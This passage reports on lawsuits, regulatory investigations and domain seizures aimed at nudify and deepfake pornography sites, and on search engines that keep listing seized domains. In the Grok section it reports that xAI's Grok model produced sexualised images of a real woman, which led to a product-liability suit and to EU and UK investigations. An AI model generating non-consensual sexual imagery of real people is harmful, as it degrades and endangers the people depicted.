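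The suit showed that a city can act against these businesses without a law written for them, but it had less effect on the market. Many nudify sites were still running when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted them in 2026, and a site that blocks users in California remains open to people elsewhere.

Meta sued a Hong Kong company in June 2025 to stop it from advertising nudify apps on Facebook and Instagram. The case concerned Meta's own advertising rules, so the Hong Kong company could have found customers elsewhere even if Meta had won completely. The lawsuit didn't stop other advertisers, and Indicator was still finding thousands of nudify ads on Meta's platforms six months later.

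The legal actions over Grok test whether a large company is legally responsible for what its own model makes. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, and Ofcom opened one under the Online Safety Act. The same month, the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York over sexualised pictures of her. She claimed that Grok was a defectively designed product, an argument meant to avoid Section 230 by focusing on what the company built rather than what a user posted.

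American states have now joined in. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, xAI's owner, only in late November, so courts have yet to rule on their claims. xAI itself acted faster, restricting the feature within weeks of the first complaints, long before any court could decide a case.

US authorities also seized deepfake sites in 2026. A seizure doesn't need the operator's cooperation, so it is useful against people who ignore lawsuits from abroad. But search engines can keep listing a site's pages after it has gone. Shultz and colleagues found such leftover listings for 26 members of the European Parliament, from domains that had been seized or otherwise removed. A search for one of those politicians could still link her name to pornography that nobody could open. The researchers recommend that search engines delete every result for a domain once the authorities have seized it.
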